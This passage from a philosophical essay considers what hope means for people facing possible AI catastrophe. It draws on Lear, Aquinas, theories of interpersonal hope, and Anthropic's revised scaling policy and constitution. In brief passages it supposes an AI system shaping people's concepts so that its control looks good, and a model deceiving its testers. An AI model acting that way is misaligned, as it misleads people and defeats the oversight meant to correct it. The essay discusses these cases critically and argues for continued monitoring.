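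Sherman also notices that Lear considers the catastrophe from the Crow's standpoint, asking how they could live well rather than what people owe one another. That is a reasonable choice for a book about hope, but it leaves out the government that put the Crow on the reservation.

### Merit when machines do the work

Lear meant his account to apply beyond the Crow. The Marginalian (2016) quotes his remark that every culture tends to have a blind spot about its own possible devastation. Other writers have since applied his idea to environmental collapse. *On Preservation*, an editorial in the magazine The Point, applies it to large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots.

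The editorial in The Point compares merit with counting coups. People who argue about who has merit and how much it should matter assume they can tell what a person has achieved. Companies now sell AI systems for every sort of task, and often advertise how easily customers can pass off the results as their own. The editorial warns that young people who grow up with such offers may not see why it matters who did the work. Someone who insists on writing her own essay would then look like someone who insists on using a typewriter. Her teacher might still forbid cheating, but he would find it hard to explain why cheating is wrong.

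The same could happen to authenticity, expertise and deliberation if people judge everything by whether it "works". The Point gives the example of a couple who may forget why they wanted to hear from each other if a model trained on their messages can write a more moving love letter than either of them could.

In Dreyfus's terms, the editorial is mostly about unintelligibility. People could still write their own essays and love letters, but they would no longer see the point. That loss is harder to notice than the Crow's, because the people best placed to complain about it wouldn't miss anything.

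The prediction about merit may be too gloomy. People still admire strong chess players decades after computers began to beat the best of them. But organizers protect that admiration by banning computer help during games. The Point recommends something similar, that people create places where they can read, write and argue without AI, such as college classrooms with their own codes of conduct and reading groups that ban digital technology. It also warns against futile resistance and says critics should listen to people who think AI has improved their lives.

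The Point suggests that even radical hope may not suit the worst case. The Crow lost one set of ethical concepts, but they kept the intellect, imagination and practical judgment that people use to make new ones. Some technologists look forward to a merger of people and machines that would leave these faculties behind. If that happened, there might be nobody left who could do what Plenty Coups did. The Point therefore argues that people should do what they can to preserve their concepts and practices now, instead of hoping that something like them will reappear in the distant future.

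This overstates the conflict between preservation and radical hope. Plenty Coups fought to keep the land, and for a century after the Crow could no longer count coups in the old way, they remembered what a coup was. Otherwise, Sanders would have had nothing to revive. The researcher can join an AI-free reading group and also hope that her grandchildren will find forms of merit she hasn't thought of.

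People disagree about which changes to hope for. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, a collection of expert opinions, Jaak Tepandi writes that the best we can hope for is the integration of humans and artificial organisms, which sounds much like The Point's worst case. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out what people could still care about once technology had solved their practical problems. A reader convinced by one of his answers doesn't need radical hope, because she can say what she is hoping for.

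### Where the analogy fails

Radical hope is possible only if some people survive. Lear wrote about the Crow, who lived on after their culture collapsed, but even they worry about survival. When he spoke at their tribal college, the elders wanted to know how the Jews, his own people, had avoided dying out, because they weren't sure the Crow would still exist in fifty years. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to find a new way to live. Radical hope therefore doesn't apply to the 70% chance of extinction that the researcher sees. She can only have the ordinary hope that extinction won't happen.

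AI systems might survive us and enjoy goods of their own. That may be worth hoping for, but it isn't the hope Lear had in mind. He deliberately changed Kant's question "For what may I hope?" to "For what may we hope?" Plenty Coups wanted the Crow themselves to flourish, and the settlers' success would have been little comfort to him.

The Crow chief Plenty Coups couldn't stop the settlers or the slaughter of the buffalo, so adapting was probably the best he could do. But people are still building very powerful AI, and governments could restrict it. A researcher who adapted now to the end of human control, while she still had a chance of preventing it, would be giving up too early. Plenty Coups's situation is closer to that of a translator in Seoul who has no say in what AI companies build and has to find another way to make a living.

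Who recommends the hope also matters. According to City Journal's *Something Like Fire*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience worried about jobs that they were "about to enter the greatest golden age". Plenty Coups asked his people to trust a future that others had forced on them and that he would have to live in too. Altman is helping to bring about the change he asks people to welcome, so they can reasonably ask him for more detail.

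The most serious problem is that hope for a good nobody can describe could excuse almost anything. Whatever happens, someone can say that the good is there but we lack the concepts to see it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known pessimists about AI, once came close to this attitude. Arc quotes him as writing in 1998 that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". The Singularity is a predicted moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. He added that he didn't know what the Singularity would do with us.

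The approval of later generations wouldn't settle whether the outcome was good either. Lear thinks people can recognize the new good only in retrospect, using concepts they acquire along the way. But an AI system that controlled what people read and learned could give them concepts that made their situation look excellent. They might then sincerely report that something good had emerged, whether or not it had.

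Lear's example suggests a way to limit the excuse. Plenty Coups couldn't describe the good life to come, but he knew some things that would be bad, including losing the land and leaving the young too ignorant to defend themselves. *Adorno on Hope* describes a more general version of this approach. Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher whose work was shaped by the Holocaust, thought that a bad world had damaged people's ability to imagine a good one. He suspected that even socialist visions of a full life still contained the greed of the society that produced them. On one interpretation, he based his ethics on what is bad for people because he thought nobody could know what is good for them.

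The researcher can likewise leave open what people will value in 2100 and still refuse to call an outcome good if it required killing most of them, or if the survivors couldn't criticize the system they lived under. Sanders argued with the museum for a year before anyone said she had counted coups. If people who survive the arrival of very powerful AI say they are living well, the researcher would want to know whether they could have argued as Sanders did.

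## Hope as a virtue between despair and presumption

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas treats hope as a virtue opposed by two vices, despair and presumption. Presumption is roughly counting on a good outcome without due regard for what it takes to get it. The AI researcher's despairing colleague may hope too little. A person who can't say what she is hoping for may hope too much, because she may never have to admit that she was disappointed. Most of the accounts so far are about whether the researcher hopes at all or whether she may hope, but with a scheme like this she could also ask whether she hopes well.

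### Aquinas's two kinds of hope

The first kind is a passion, or emotion. In *Of The Irascible Passions, And First, Of Hope And Despair*, an earlier part of the same work, Aquinas gives four conditions for its object:

- It is good, whereas people fear what is bad.
- It is in the future, whereas people enjoy what they already have.
- It is difficult to get, whereas people can desire things that are easy to get.
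- It is possible to get, whereas people despair of what they think they can't get.

The standard account has only the first and last of these conditions, so it lets the researcher hope that a scientific barrier to very powerful AI already exists. Aquinas also requires that the object of hope lie in the future, so he would have to say that she hopes for something still to come, such as the barrier saving humanity. His third condition, that the good be difficult to attain, fits her hope better, since she could not easily secure human survival.

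Aquinas thinks even dogs have the passion of hope. A dog will run after a hare that is close, but not one that is far away. Young people and drunks have a lot of hope, partly because they overlook dangers and their own shortcomings. He also thinks hope helps people act, because they pay attention when they know something is difficult and make an effort when they think it is possible. Feeling safe makes people careless only if it makes the task seem less difficult, and then they also hope less.

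The passion of hope isn't a virtue. For Aquinas, a virtue makes a person and her actions good, and nobody can misuse it. People can have too much or too little of the passion, and they can misuse it, as a burglar does when he hopes that the family is away.

The second kind is a theological virtue, a settled habit of the will by which a person relies on God's help to reach eternal happiness. Nobody can misuse it, because nobody can rely on that help too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought people couldn't acquire this hope by practice and had to receive it from God.

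For Aquinas, hope has a midpoint only in what a person expects to obtain. She can presume she will obtain things beyond her, or despair of things she is capable of. Strictly speaking, then, hope isn't a midpoint between two vices, as courage is between cowardice and rashness.

### The two vices

Aquinas considers despair a vice because it goes with the false opinion that God refuses to pardon people who repent. But a man may believe in general that the Church can forgive sins and still despair, feeling that there is no hope for someone in his state. Similarly, the researcher's despairing colleague puts humanity's chances at 5% when asked, but when he sits down to work, it seems to him that nothing he does could matter.

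Aquinas traces this despair to sloth, by which he means a sadness that weighs the spirit down. A sorrowful man thinks mostly of sad things unless he makes a great effort to think of something else. Chignell's theory, in which hope depends on attention, doesn't explain why two people with the same credence attend to different things. Sorrow is a plausible explanation in the colleague's case.

Aquinas describes two forms of presumption. In one, a man relies on his own power and attempts something beyond it, usually because he wants glory. In the other, he relies on God for something God won't give, such as pardon without repentance. The second man's mistake is about what God does, not about how much to trust God.

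Aquinas also says that a person who sins in the hope of being forgiven is presumptuous if he means to go on sinning, and his hope makes the sin worse. If he means to stop and repent, he isn't presumptuous, and his hope makes the sin less serious. Presumption resembles hope as cunning resembles prudence, but a presumptuous person has no fear.

### What is lost without God's help

Someone who applies this scheme to AI can put too much trust in any helper, because governments, companies and scientists can all fail. Aquinas's reason for ranking presumption as less serious than despair also does not apply. He thinks mercy is more natural to God than punishment, but there is no reason to expect an AI system to be merciful to people who built it carelessly.

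When Aquinas's account of hope is applied to AI catastrophe, the greatest loss is his argument that despair is a vice. Aquinas holds on faith that God offers salvation, so he can say that anyone who despairs of it is mistaken. But he says it would be no sin for a physician to despair of healing a patient, or for anyone to despair of becoming rich. Nobody has promised that humanity will survive AI, so despairing of its survival may be no more a vice than the physician's despair.

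*Aquinas on the Passion of Despair* takes a harder line, arguing that on Aquinas's account despair stupefies the soul, so it can't lead to any good end and people must always avoid it. Aquinas noticed an apparent exception in war, where soldiers who despair of escape fight harder. He explained that they fight because they still hope to avenge themselves. But this explanation partly concedes the objection that despair can be useful, because giving up on one thing can leave a person free to hope for another. For example, a researcher who despairs of alignment may become an excellent campaigner for a ban.

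For Aquinas, the standard for ordinary hope is the virtue of magnanimity, or greatness of soul, which governs a person's hope of doing great things by her own power. The first form of presumption is contrary to this virtue. The researcher can use this standard to judge her hope of building a good deception test. It is less useful for judging her hope that humanity survives, because survival depends mostly on other people.

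### Whether hope needs a virtue of its own

Philosophers have tried to define a moral virtue of hope that doesn't depend on God. In *The Virtue of Hope*, Kadlac (2015) argues that hope is a virtue because it gives people a more realistic view of the future than optimism or pessimism, and because it promotes courage and solidarity. He means lasting hopes that people organize their lives around, such as the hope of a career in a museum, not a brief fixation on the lottery.

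Bobier (2017), in *Why Hope is not a Moral Virtue*, sides with Aquinas. Milona, in *Discovering the Virtue of Hope*, agrees with Bobier that Kadlac has shown only that hope is a valuable emotion. Fear is also valuable, since it keeps people away from cliffs, but courage is the virtue that governs it. Hoping well might likewise come from virtues we already recognize rather than from a separate virtue of hope.

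Bobier has two further arguments, both quoted by Milona. The first is that each moral virtue has its own area of life. Courage governs fear and confidence in danger, and temperance governs desires for bodily pleasure. Hope has no such area, because people hope for things as different as a research grant, a friend remembering their birthday and world peace. The second is that hoping well takes two different abilities, judging accurately how likely something is and wanting the right things to the right degree, so calling both "the virtue of hope" wrongly treats two traits as one.

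Milona answers the first argument by identifying decisions about how to spend one's time as an area for hope. He thinks the virtue of hope is close to what people mean by "having your priorities straight." His example is Vincent, a literature professor whose son's school play opens on the night he is finishing a paper. Vincent hasn't promised to go, and his son would understand if he didn't. If Vincent's central hopes are for the right things and in the right order, he will go, and he will do so to support his son rather than to avoid an argument with his spouse.

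On this model, a hope can be for the right thing and still be too strong compared with a person's other hopes. The researcher may be right to hope for humanity's survival given a 5% chance of it, but if she hasn't visited her father in a year, her priorities may be out of order.

But presumption is hard to identify with the priorities model. Suppose an engineer puts his family first, then his job, then his garden, and gives no time to AI safety because he assumes that someone will solve the problem. His priorities look badly wrong unless he is right. The model doesn't show how much attention the problem needs, so he can't use it to judge whether he is taking too much for granted.

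Bobier's second argument applies here too. Milona replies that hope needn't include a belief about the odds. A man who has been lucky with the number eight may feel that a scratch card called "Lucky 8s" will win, even though he believes it almost certainly won't. Habit produced the feeling, and training can correct it, as it can correct fear. The reply works for scratch cards because anyone can find out the odds and train his feelings to match. The engineer doesn't know the odds of an AI catastrophe, and training his feelings won't reveal them. Bobier seems right that the engineer needs a separate ability to weigh evidence. Milona can fairly add that brave people also need this ability, to judge danger, and nobody concludes from this that courage isn't a virtue.

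Linda Zagzebski's definition of virtue, which Milona adopts with reservations, poses a more serious difficulty for hope in long shots. It includes "reliable success" in reaching the virtue's end. If that end is human survival, nobody can reliably reach it when the chance of survival is 5%. Milona leaves open whether virtue requires success. He would do better to deny that it does, since a good doctor may lose most of her patients in an epidemic.

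### Hope as a virtue of inquirers and citizens

Others have proposed narrower virtues. In 2013 Nancy Snow argued that hope can be an intellectual virtue, a trait of good inquirers, like open-mindedness. Aaron Cobb questioned her account in 2015. The proposal is attractive for researchers who test methods of AI oversight, because they are unlikely to keep working on a question they think has no answer. But a good inquirer must also be willing to discover that oversight doesn't work, so hoping to find out whether it works is easier to count as an intellectual virtue than hoping that it does.

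In *(Good) Hope as an Intellectual and Civic Virtue of the Imagination*, Tanesini (2023) describes hope as a cluster of thoughts, feelings and behavior that matters to communities as well as individuals. Snow (2018) defines civic hope as a settled openness to what people could achieve through democratic government, which includes believing that democracy's aims are possible. By this definition, a citizen who wants a law on AI testing can have civic hope while expecting to lose the vote.

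Michael Lamb applies the structure of Aquinas's theological virtue of hope to democracy. In his account, the virtue perfects citizens' acts of hoping in one another to achieve democratic goods. But people can rely too much on their fellow citizens, whereas they cannot rely too much on God. Aquinas permitted hope in other people only as secondary helpers.

Milona worries that philosophers could go on adding virtues for particular areas, such as parenting and politics, without end. Mason (2022) avoids this by giving hope a more general role. She calls it a "structural virtue" that people need for the kind of project that gives a life meaning. Without it, they tend to slip into despair, fantasy and cynicism. She thinks it matters most in turbulent times, when people may have no grounds for expecting things to go well. Of the secular versions, hers fits hope without optimism best. She also adds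 cynicism to Aquinas's pair of vices, despair and presumption, because a cynic may sneer at everyone trying to bring about a good outcome without either giving up on it or counting on it.

In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes technomoral courage as a reliable disposition toward intelligent fear and hope about the dangers and opportunities of new technologies. Aquinas's presumptuous person would lack this virtue because he has no fear, while a researcher who lies awake worrying about AI could have it. But people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which fears are intelligent.

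### Van der Lugt's hopeful pessimist

The philosopher Mara van der Lugt relies less on the odds. The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* discusses her book *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) and quotes her on Albert Camus. Camus, who was active in the French resistance, distrusted hope in any great idea, religious or secular, because he thought it distracted people from reality. Van der Lugt finds in him a philosophy in which people act without "any confidence of victory" because they owe it to one another to prevent suffering.

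She recommends that people strive for change without expecting anything from their efforts except the knowledge that they have done their moral duty. She still leaves room for hope because, she writes, the future is uncertain and could always change for the better as well as for the worse. A hopeful pessimist avoids presumption because she doesn't count on anyone, including herself, to succeed, and she avoids despair in Aquinas's sense because she doesn't withdraw.

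A person who asks only whether she has done her duty may stop caring whether it works. For example, a campaigner who marches every Saturday against a data center that has already been built may feel that she has done what was required, but a single letter to a legislator undecided on AI testing would have done more good. Van der Lugt can answer this worry from her own reading of Camus, in which people should prevent suffering "as best we can", since the campaigner isn't doing that. She can still have a duty to act when the odds are poor, but she has to compare the odds of her options.

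### Despair and presumption about AI

For Aquinas, despair is a movement of withdrawal, so it can include the researcher's resigned colleague, who has calmly stopped trying, as well as the one who can't bear to read the papers. Whether their despair is a fault depends on whether they could still do something useful. If they couldn't, they are no more at fault than the physician who despairs of curing an incurable patient.

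A person can also give up on a good outcome and help bring about the bad one. Aquinas warned that people who lose hope "rush headlong into sin". A modern case would be an engineer who decides that the race to build very powerful AI can't be stopped and that he may as well be paid to take part. In a September 2026 essay in Prospect, Sasha Mudd mentions the familiar argument that if responsible companies stop, irresponsible ones will carry on.

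Some people who join AI companies have not despaired. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, says he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. This answers the charge of despair well, because he names a condition under which he would leave. A critic could still accuse him of presumption, for overrating what a safety researcher can achieve inside such a company, and he would have to answer with evidence about his work.

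The most common charge of presumption is against people who expect technology to solve the problems it creates. The Irish Times complains that a general hope that technology will rescue us has weakened action on climate change, and that governments are irrationally exuberant about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is an obvious target of this charge. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Mudd quotes, he writes: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

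Mudd explains how intelligent people could fall into presumption, though she doesn't use the word. She borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine. People building AI picture cured diseases, abundance and escape from Earth in rich detail, but they hear about the danger in terms of probabilities and alignment failures. Aquinas noticed that people who have never met an obstacle easily believe a thing is possible. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so Andreessen's confidence may have a similar cause.

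Andreessen's sentence also contains his defense. He thinks slower progress would kill people whom AI could have saved, so he isn't ignoring death. From his point of view, his critics are the complacent ones, because they assume the sick can wait. Mudd replies that the appeal of an imagined future can't by itself justify treating particular people as expendable, a principle she draws from the catastrophes of the twentieth century. But a woman who will die of cancer next year is a particular person too, and Andreessen can say that a pause treats her as expendable.

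Other people count on governments. Mudd criticizes a New York Times editorial for claiming that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", as it did with nuclear weapons. She points out that people first have to recognize the danger, and that the editorial doesn't explain how this will happen. Relaxing because society will surely decide in time would indeed be presumptuous. But the editorial's title, "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again", partly answers the charge of presumption. It is a call to action, and a writer who expected restraint to come without effort would have no reason to make one.

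A laboratory might also count on later AI systems to make earlier ones safe, and Aquinas's two sinners help distinguish two ways of doing so. One laboratory skips its safety tests, intends to keep skipping them and assumes that a future system will repair the damage. Another also hopes for help from a future system but has agreed to stop if it can't show that the system is trustworthy. The first is presumptuous in much the way Aquinas describes, because it expects pardon without repentance. The second may still be reckless, but it isn't presumptuous in that way.

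### Judging hope without agreeing on the odds

The case of the two laboratories suggests that people can recognize some cases of presumption without first agreeing on p(doom). Suppose a man thinks a good AI outcome is 90% likely, largely because he expects governments to require safety tests, but he opposes a law requiring them because he thinks things will turn out well anyway. His confidence depends on the kind of law he opposes. Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome at 5% and someone who puts it at 99% can both see this mistake.

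They can recognize some despair in the same way. The researcher's colleague may agree that his own project is worth doing at 5%, yet leave it untouched because he can't stop feeling that all is lost. He is failing by his own standards, so his friends can point this out without disputing his estimate.

These tests catch people whose conduct doesn't fit their own beliefs. They don't catch someone who is consistent but wrong about the odds, and Andreessen may be right or wrong in just this way. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cost 10 million lives, because cures would arrive later. If AI would otherwise have some chance of killing all 8 billion people, then the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, as long as it lowers that chance by more than

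10 million ÷ 8 billion = 1/800, or 0.125 percentage points.

Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the chance by a whole percentage point expects it to save 80 million lives, and will think Andreessen's hurry presumptuous. Someone who thinks it would make no difference will think the delay cruel. They don't have to agree on an exact probability to settle the argument, only on whether the reduction is larger or smaller than 1 in 800. (The 10 million is invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many people would want to count.)

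Likewise, whether the physician was right to despair of his patient depends on how likely she was to recover and what the treatment would have put her through. He can look up what happened to other patients with the same illness, but the researcher has no earlier cases to consult. When she calls Andreessen presumptuous, or he calls her despairing, neither can use past cases to prove it.

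## Hoping in people and institutions rather than for outcomes

The researcher's 5% depends heavily on what a few companies and governments do. She can hope that an AI company will act well the way she hopes a storm will miss her town. She can also place hope in the company, which means treating it as something that can listen and respond to her. People who say they have lost hope in an AI company usually mean this second kind, and they can lose it without much change in their estimate of humanity's chances.

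### Four attitudes to a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has said that it will let outside experts test its next model before release. A person can hope that it will do so without placing hope in the laboratory. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Moral Psychology of Hope* describes a similar example from Katie Stockdale. A police officer pulls over Kayla, an African-American woman, for no apparent reason. As the officer approaches her car, she hopes he or she won't use violence. Stockdale calls this "fearful hope", though the reviewer suspects that it is simply fear. On either description, Kayla isn't placing hope in the officer. Someone who regards AI companies as a menace can similarly hope that they let the testers in.

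Hoping in the laboratory means looking to it to act well, as an agent that could see why it should. This is close to Meirav's idea that hopeful people regard whatever the outcome depends on as good, but it requires less, because the researcher can hope in a laboratory she considers badly run if she thinks it can still be persuaded to act well.

Relying on the laboratory means making plans that assume it will let the testers in, such as booking their flights. Trust involves more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust quotes Annette Baier's remark that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". It adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them, because the people being monitored never get a chance to prove themselves. Likewise, a government that keeps inspectors in the laboratory around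 the clock may rely on it but doesn't trust it.

In *Hope(s) after Genocide* (2017), the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker restates the account of trust from her book *Moral Repair* (2006). When we trust people, we rely on them to behave as they should under norms we assume they share. We feel entitled to this, and if they fail, we hold them responsible. Walker thinks hope is more fundamental than trust. People who have suffered terrible wrongs may be unable to trust anyone, but if they hope that others could become trustworthy, they may risk some limited contact and see how it goes. The researcher has suffered nothing comparable, but she too can hope in a laboratory she doesn't trust, ask it for something small, and rely on it for more only if it delivers.

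### What hope in someone asks of them

In *How We Hope*, Adrienne Martin gives the example of a teenager who lies to her father about where she is spending Friday night. At first he is angry, because he expects her to be truthful. Then he decides he was asking too much of her in the circumstances, and his anger turns to disappointment. He still thinks she could have done better. Martin calls his new attitude normative hope. In a passage Stonestreet quotes, she describes it as treating a principle as "worth aspiring to, without insisting on compliance".

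With either attitude, the father treats his daughter as someone who can reason, and he is ready to exchange reasons with her. The attitudes differ in which reactions are appropriate. When people do what we expect of them, we feel nothing special, but when they do what we only hoped for, we tend to feel grateful. When they fail, expectation leads to resentment and hope to disappointment.

This disappointment differs from disappointment about events. Rain on a wedding day is disappointing, but as Rioux points out, it would be odd for the couple to feel let down by the rain. It would also be odd to feel let down by a friend who never takes up baking, however much one had looked forward to it. So hoping that someone will do something isn't enough to justify feeling let down by them.

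The main example in Martin's "Interpersonal Hope" (2020) is a father who hopes that his daughter will have a better life than his. He gives her money, schooling, encouragement and years of work, and Martin describes him as hoping to extend his own agency through hers. If she wastes the chance, he can feel let down because she has failed to appreciate what he put into it. A researcher who turned down a better salary to build deception tests for a laboratory would have a similar complaint if the laboratory never ran them.

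Most people have given AI companies no such support. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises this problem with the case of Belle, a hermit who follows a young figure skater, Alicia, on satellite television. Belle can't help Alicia or even cheer for her from the stands, yet she seems to place hope in Alicia. The reviewer suggests that such hope may depend on shared values, which people can have at a distance. This account fits the public's position better. A retired teacher who has never dealt with an AI company can still feel let down if the company claimed to share her concern for safety and then acted otherwise.

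Shared values can't be the whole basis, though, or companies could avoid complaints by claiming to value nothing except profit. Rioux asks whether it is ever appropriate to hope to achieve something through a person who doesn't want it. It may not be appropriate when a father wants his daughter to be a surgeon and she wants to paint. But a company's duty not to endanger people doesn't depend on its sharing their wish to stay alive, so people can expect it to comply.

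Sherman (2023) argues that expressing hope can help bring people into "normative space", where they answer to one another for what they do. If she is right, a letter in which a laboratory's staff tell its managers that they hope for better from them may oblige the managers to explain a later failure to the staff who wrote it.

### Hoping in someone who will probably fail

In *Interpersonal Hope and Loving Attention*, Rioux adapts a case from the novel *Berlin Alexanderplatz*. Franz wants to give up crime, drink and gambling, but he has tried before and relapsed, and he is ashamed. His partner Lina tells him that she believes in him, and this keeps him going for a while. Rioux asks whether Lina has to ignore the evidence to support him.

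Rioux thinks Lina can hope in Franz without believing that he will succeed. Like Chignell, she treats hope as a matter of attention, so Lina can know that Franz will probably relapse and still attend mainly to his success as something possible and good. Believing outright that he will succeed could hurt him, because he might waste effort on a plan that a clearer view would have ruled out. Believing that there is some good in him somewhere doesn't help much either, because it overlooks who he is in particular and may deepen his shame.

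Predicting that someone will fail doesn't make hope in them irrational, because Martin requires only that the hoper think the person can do better. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Matthew Benton adds that whether it is rational to keep hoping as contrary evidence builds up depends partly on how well you would cope with another disappointment. If a laboratory has broken three promises and left a researcher unable to work, she may do better to stop hoping in it, even if her colleague can cope with continuing.

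Not all of Lina's reasons apply to a company. Rioux bases them on love and friendship, and thinks hope can be rational for a friend when it wouldn't be for a stranger. Nobody owes Anthropic the loyalty Lina owes Franz. The researcher's reason to hope in a company she expects to fail has to be that it might respond, or that she needs to work with people there who are trying to make it respond. If neither is true, she can stop hoping in the company and still hope that things go well.

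### Anthropic's pledge and its pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

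The company also gave competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense in the circumstances, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and to release reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers outside review of those reports and what the whole industry should do.

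Whether people should have been angry or only disappointed depends on what the company had given them a right to expect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day, is a personal defense of the change by someone at Anthropic. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But the post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

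A careful reader of the old policy was therefore given less than a promise, so disappointment seems the right response for her. People who knew only the public message have more reason to feel resentment. The company benefited from appearing to be bound by the policy, so it can't fairly answer them by pointing to the small print.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as breaking commitments but credits the company with doing so openly, which he considers more honest than breaking them quietly later. Walker's account explains why openness helps only partly. According to Wilburn's review of *Moral Repair*, Walker thinks resentment calls for someone to reaffirm the violated norm. Anthropic admitted that it was giving up the norm and argued that the norm made sense only if others adopted it too. Wilburn adds that admitting a mistake gives little comfort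 if the person is likely to repeat it. The researcher might likewise ask which of the new commitments Anthropic would keep if a rival ignored them.

On 31 August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are settings in which a model practices tasks and its developer rewards success. The company did hold back, but pausing some environments for weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development while rivals catch up, so the pause is only modest evidence about what Anthropic would do in the harder case.

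On Martin's account, the loss of the pledge in February also changed how people should react to a pause. While the pledge stood, the company would have been keeping its word by pausing for safety, and nobody needed to feel grateful. Once the pledge was gone, people could only hope for a pause, so some gratitude might be appropriate. But this has limits, since we don't usually thank a driver for braking at a crossing. If the training was endangering other people, they were entitled to the pause regardless of the policy.

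To see what these events do to the chance of a good AI outcome, let W be the claim that Anthropic would hold back at real cost to itself if its safeguards were inadequate, and G the claim that the outcome is good. Then

P(G) = P(W) × P(G | W) + P(¬W) × P(G | ¬W).

The researcher's figures might change like this (all of them are invented):

| | Chance that Anthropic would hold back | Chance of a good outcome if it would | Chance of a good outcome if it wouldn't | Overall chance of a good outcome |
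|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February | 50% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| After version 3.0 | 30% | 6% | 4% | 4.6% |
| After the August pause | 40% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

In February her confidence in the company falls by 20 points, but her estimate of the chance of a good outcome falls by less than half a point, because Anthropic is only one of several developers. In August the pause raises her confidence in the company, but her estimate of the chance of a good outcome falls. She takes the pause as a sign that training was more dangerous than she had realized, so she lowers both of the middle figures.

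If she accepts Kaplan's argument, she might also see February differently. She might think that a company that paused alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals, so that the chance of a good outcome is 4% if Anthropic would hold back and 6% if it wouldn't. If her probability that Anthropic would hold back (the first column) then falls from 50% to 30%, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 5% to 5.4%. She could think the company less likely to restrain itself and, for that reason, humanity slightly safer.

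The first column measures a prediction, and hope in the company can also change independently of it. Two people might both put the chance at 30% after February. One sends Anthropic's safety staff her evidence that a safeguard is weak and asks for a reply. The other now sees the company, like the weather, as something he can't appeal to, and writes only to his member of Congress. He can still hope that the company behaves well, but he no longer hopes in it as she does.

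### Whether a company can let anyone down

A company has no feelings, and the people who made a promise on its behalf may have left by the time it has to be kept. People do feel betrayed by institutions, but they can feel this way even when no agent betrayed them. Walker quotes Claudine Kayitesi, a survivor of the Rwandan genocide, who said that her neighbors and the authorities had betrayed her, and then that life had. Unlike her neighbors, life could not have acted otherwise and can't be made to answer for what happened.

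Companies seem closer to the neighbors. Anthropic gave reasons for version 3.0, critics replied, and the company could take their replies into account in the next version. That is the exchange of reasons that Martin's kind of hope requires. Staff can also press a company from inside, as some do in joint appeals, and an outsider may hope mostly in them. But if a company published reasons and never changed anything in response to objections, there would be little point in addressing it.

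But hoping in an institution helps it less than hoping in a friend helps the friend. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) argues that the things that lead people to trust reasonably between two individuals, or within a small community, are often missing with a large institution. Lina's hope works partly because Franz loves her and sees her face when she speaks, whereas a chief executive who receives 10,000 hopeful letters probably reads a summary.

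It is also risky to act on such hope the way a parent might with a child. A parent may leave a teenager in charge of the house while half expecting a party, because being trusted might make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, think there is little room for it when governments seek expert advice, since no institution would consult someone it considered unable or unwilling to do the job. Similarly, a government that expects an AI laboratory to hide bad test results shouldn't let it grade its own tests in the hope that trust will make it more honest. The government can tell the laboratory that it hopes for honesty and still send its own testers.

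### Hope in an AI system

Anthropic also expresses hopes about its models. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which it uses in training, describes the character and values that the company hopes the model will have and recognize as its own. The company adds that it wants to know where Claude disagrees, which goes beyond specifying how a machine should behave.

These passages could be an example of what philosophers call a proleptic mechanism. Rioux takes the idea from Miranda Fricker, who describes leading someone to recognize a reason they don't yet fully appreciate by treating them as if they already recognized it. For example, a parent thanks a small boy for being gentle with the cat, and he starts to be gentle. Addressing a model as honest might help make it honest, and the effect could be very direct because the constitution is used in training.

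That directness also weakens the comparison. The boy can see what is good about being gentle, or he can refuse. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it behaves as intended, and a model that has learned to write about its values in the constitution's terms may not have been persuaded of anything. If Claude then deceived its testers, Anthropic's staff might feel let down, but they might equally conclude that the training was faulty. The right reaction depends on whether the model can recognize a reason and act on it, which nobody can yet determine by reading what it writes.

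Anthropic doesn't have to settle it first, as long as it doesn't rely on the hope. It asks Claude in the same constitution not to undermine human oversight during the present period, partly in case training has given the model bad values without anyone noticing. By Baier's standard, a developer that keeps monitoring its model doesn't fully trust it. The developer can still hope in the model, and monitoring gives it a way to find out whether that hope was misplaced. If it stopped monitoring because the model spoke well of honesty, it would be confusing hope with trust.

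### Whether hope lets the powerful off

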